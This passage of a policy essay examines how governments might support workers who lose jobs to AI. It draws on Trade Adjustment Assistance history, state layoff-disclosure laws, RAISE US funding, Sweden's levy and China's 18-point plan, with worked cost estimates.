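The question is harder for AI, even with full access to a firm's books. Suppose an insurer has 200 claims staff. New software halves the time needed for 40% of their work, so the firm needs 20% fewer people. In the same year, the insurer loses a quarter of its customers. It now needs 200 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 120 staff, so 80 people lose their jobs.

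- Counting the software first, it cost 40 jobs, and the lost customers cost the other 40.
- Counting the customers first, they cost 50 jobs and the software cost 30.

Neither order is more correct. All 80 job losses would probably have failed TAA's 1962 rule, which required imports to be the major cause, but would have passed the 2015 rule, which required only that trade had "contributed importantly". If the customers left for a rival that used AI to cut its prices, AI caused all 80 losses, though the insurer's own records would not show it.

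### New York's question about automation

Since March 2025, New York's WARN form has included a box for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers who tick it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review (2026). In nearly a year, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering almost 28,300 workers, and none cited AI, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The count was still zero in December 2026, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026).

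Either AI played no part in these layoffs or employers did not report it. Employers' public announcements make the second explanation more likely. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which counts announced job cuts, found that American employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of all the cuts they announced. They cited it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The figures are national and include cuts not yet made, so they do not prove that any particular New York form was wrong. Some announcements may also exaggerate AI's role to please investors. But a firm has less to gain from mentioning AI on a form that goes to its workers, their union and local officials. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without guidance on what counts and whether an answer is compulsory.

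The answer currently has no consequences. If benefits depended on it, workers would press their employer to tick the box. An employer might well agree if doing so cost nothing extra, since companies filed 36% of TAA petitions. If ticking the box also triggered a charge on firms that automate, employers would have a strong reason to leave it blank.

Other legislators are copying the idea anyway. California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that requires layoff notices to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. Connecticut's version began in October. In Congress, senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2025 that would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. House members introduced their own version in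 June 2026, but it had not become law by December. New York's legislature went further and voted to make private employers report how AI affects their workforce, but the sponsors were still urging the governor to sign in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

All of these measures collect information but give laid-off workers nothing. California's unemployment claims tracker looks more promising as a source of statistics because it relies on the worker's old occupation rather than the employer's account of the layoff.

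### The price of helping everyone

Leibenluft concludes that most of the help should go to displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs, with a supplement for people whose occupation is shrinking. The reasons include speed and fairness. An AI-only scheme could give generous help to a laid-off lawyer and much less to a cleaner who lost a job the same week for some other reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. In 1973, President Nixon similarly proposed phasing out TAA and paying better unemployment benefits to all workers.

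Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, expecting AI's effects to be uneven and favoring targeted, adaptive policy over sweeping intervention. The best argument for this view is cost. Americans lose about 30 million jobs a year. If one in twenty of those workers took a course at TAA's average price of $13,062, the bill would be nearly $20 billion a year, about 18 times what states get in WIOA grants for displaced workers. Many of the trainees would have found similar work without a course.

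A universal scheme could limit that cost by reserving its expensive help for people who are likely to struggle to find work. American states have used statistical models since the 1990s to predict which new claimants will probably use up their unemployment insurance, and they call those people in for help with job search. This doesn't require anyone to establish why the job ended. But a model built on past claims would be slow to reflect worsening prospects in an occupation that AI had only just begun to shrink.

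Neither approach reaches young graduates who were never hired, the group with the clearest evidence of harm from AI so far.

### Starting before the layoff

California's new law will give workers more information about why they are losing their jobs, but it keeps the notice period at 60 days and doesn't change the penalties or the size of layoff covered, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). New York requires 90 days' notice from employers with 50 or more staff. The evidence for longer notice is firmer than the evidence for disclosure, since the Swedish study of 55-year-olds found that longer notice shortened time out of work and raised later pay.

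Dunn suggests that everyone who receives a notice be enrolled in benefits automatically, with no petition and no investigator's ruling on the cause of the job loss. But few people who lose jobs get a notice. New York has about 6% of American jobs, so its share of the 30 million yearly losses would be about 1.8 million. Its notices covered 28,300 workers, less than 2% of that.

Leibenluft's version would reach more people. The government would list occupations or industries at high risk, and anyone who lost a job in one of them would qualify without further proof. If the list covered only the 6.1 million people in exposed occupations who are least able to adapt, mostly clerks and secretaries, about 1.1 million of them would qualify in an ordinary year at the average rate of job loss, even if AI eliminated no jobs. That is probably an overestimate, because office jobs tend to be steadier than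 most. If a quarter of those who qualified took a course, as under TAA, they would need about 286,000 places, almost twice the number of courses that WIOA pays for in a year.

Leibenluft argues that policymakers should err on the side of helping too many people, including many whom AI had not harmed. Drawing up the list of occupations is a bigger problem. Published rankings of AI exposure differ considerably, and people in an occupation that the government left off would again have to prove that AI had harmed them.

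Help could also start while people still have their jobs. Leibenluft proposes letting workers in risky occupations use the services early, or paying firms to move staff into new roles. With the second idea, as with tax breaks for new factories, the government would pay for some things firms would have done anyway. If a state paid $5,000 for every worker a firm retrained and kept, and one in ten of them would otherwise have lost their job, each job saved would cost $50,000. Bartik found that tax incentives change the outcome for 2% to 25% of the jobs they subsidise. At those rates, each job saved would cost between $20,000 and $250,000.

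Money has to arrive on time too. In the early 2000s, 19 states ran out of TAA training money. The 1974 law created a trust fund for TAA that was meant to grow with imports, but the government never put it into effect. Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, propose a national floor for unemployment benefits and extra help that begins automatically when layoffs rise. With such a trigger, those states would not have had to wait for Congress, though it could not have supplied teachers or advisers.

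### Company money and public money

RAISE US is the largest new scheme in the United States. Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched it in June 2026 with more than $500 million. Its first partner states were Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), Raimondo does not expect bold action from Congress for several years and wants states to test ideas that Congress can adopt later. The plans include apprenticeships, training tied to employers' needs, support for people between jobs, and new incentives for companies to retrain their staff. By late October, companies and donors had committed over $735 million towards a goal of $1 billion, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026).

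That would pay once for about 56,000 courses at TAA's average price. If 3% of American jobs disappeared in a year, it would come to about $150 for each person affected. RAISE US can therefore test programmes but could not run one on the scale of a large shock. It also depends on donors. In the 1980s states had to apply for TAA's administrative money every year, which kept them from hiring permanent staff. Donor commitments that last several years only postpone that problem.

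Sweden's job security councils avoid it with a levy of about 0.3% of the wage bill, which employers pay in good years and bad. A levy at that rate on all American pay, about $11.8 trillion a year, would raise roughly $35 billion, more than 30 times the WIOA grants for displaced workers. But a firm that replaced half its staff with software would pay half as much, so revenue would fall as need rose.

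Other proposals would charge the firms that gain from AI. Dunn suggests that states license AI companies and collect a fee from them, while Leibenluft mentions taxes on those who profit most. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider how the government might tax or own capital in scenarios where its owners receive a larger share of national income. A levy on wages would do worst in those scenarios. Litan (2026), in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, proposes a costed insurance scheme as an alternative.

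There is less agreement about who should run the help. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly so that more workers come into contact with a union. Unions did help workers use TAA, and the joint committee at Armour learned from its early failures. But American union membership is at a historic low, as Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges. Unions would have to build offices in places like Lexington, where Tyson's plant had no union, and politicians who dislike unions would have another reason to cut the budget.

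### Slowing adoption in one place

The schemes so far take the pace of AI as given, but China's central government has started to question it. According to Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan in autumn 2026 that tells officials to assess the risk to jobs before approving high-impact AI projects. The plan also urges employers to give advance notice and help affected staff. An AI-generated digest published with the article adds that officials should be cautious about AI in labour-intensive industries. According to the digest, the plan includes "unemployment buffer periods", retraining and income support, but does not specify who would fund them.

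That gap could decide whether the plan works. If local governments bear the cost, the places with the most workers to protect may have the least money, as happened in American towns exposed to Chinese imports. A local government that delays a project also loses some of the tax revenue the project would have brought in.

Dunn proposes that US states require businesses to complete a labour impact assessment, modelled on environmental impact assessments, before adopting AI. The assessment would include a plan for reducing the harm. Brookings describes state rules that keep a human involved in automated work, and a "right to retraining", as promising ideas that few people yet understand well.

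Levy Yeyati's model supports delay at the worst moment, when one more layoff lengthens the queue for everyone. But it treats the country as one economy. If a city restricts AI in local call centres, the operator may move the calls elsewhere or lose the contract to a faster rival. Local delay should work better for jobs that can't move, such as those in hospitals, schools and government offices.

This matters for clerical workers because the places with the highest shares of vulnerable clerical workers include state capitals and college towns. A state government could slow AI job loss there without regulating other employers, since it employs clerks itself. Suppose a state has 1,000 clerks and new software means it needs only 700. If 10% leave each year and the state doesn't replace them, it reaches 700 in about three years and five months with no layoffs. Over that time it pays for about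 478 years of work it doesn't need, which at $46,800 a year comes to about $22 million, or $75,000 for each layoff avoided.

In Levy Yeyati's model, one layoff at the peak costs other job seekers about $95,000, and one five years later costs about $34,000. On those figures, it makes sense for a state to wait during the rush but not afterwards. The comparison leaves out what the clerks gain by keeping their jobs and what else the state could have done with the $22 million. Waiting does not help the young people who would have applied for the vacancies.

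### Does aid become an excuse?

By the 1970s American unions were calling TAA "burial insurance", meaning poor compensation for jobs the government could have protected. Leibenluft takes the charge seriously because TAA failed most of the workers hurt by imports and also gave politicians an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses. The United States did not use special safeguards available against sudden surges of Chinese goods, and Leibenluft doubts that even a much better TAA would have justified that choice.

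There is some evidence that aid has this effect. Counties with a record of successful TAA petitions asked for tariffs less often. Supporters of freer trade count that as a success, while anyone who thinks the tariffs were justified could take it as proof of the objection. RAISE US, whose backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, can be read in the same two ways. Anthropic says in its policy framework that it is working to prevent or minimise displacement. A company can mean that and still benefit if a retraining fund makes limits on automation seem less urgent. The president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, sits on the advisory board, which gives workers' representatives a voice but not control of the money.

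Withholding aid to keep up the pressure would be a poor answer, because laid-off workers would suffer for it. Leibenluft wants governments to pursue aid for its own sake and not trade it for other policies, as Congress repeatedly did with TAA and trade bills. Leibenluft would also strengthen collective bargaining and change tax rules that reward replacing people with machines. Legislators probably would not pass generous aid without getting something in return, given how often they cut TAA.

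### Schemes with results and schemes with plans

| Scheme | Stage in December 2026 | Results |
|---|---|---|
| New York's question on WARN notices | Running since March 2025 | No notice has cited AI |
| Connecticut's disclosure rule | Running since October 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| California's disclosure law | Starts in July 2027 | None yet |
| RAISE US | Raising money and setting up state pilots | None reported |
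| China's 18-point plan | National guidance issued | None reported |
| Federal bill on reporting AI layoffs | Before Congress | None |
| AI Adjustment Assistance, union-run insurance, eligibility by occupation | Proposals | None, though TAA, Sweden's councils and the Armour fund tested parts of them |

RAISE US is in the best position to add to this record. It will judge itself by "whether workers land and keep good jobs", according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). That is a better target than course completions, but without a comparison group, a pilot could meet it even if it made no difference.

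A lottery for places would fix this at modest cost. Suppose 70% of displaced workers would be in a good job after two years without the pilot, and the pilot raises that to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,250 people in the pilot and 1,250 outside it. At $13,062 each, the pilot places would cost about $16 million, roughly 2% of what RAISE US had raised by October.
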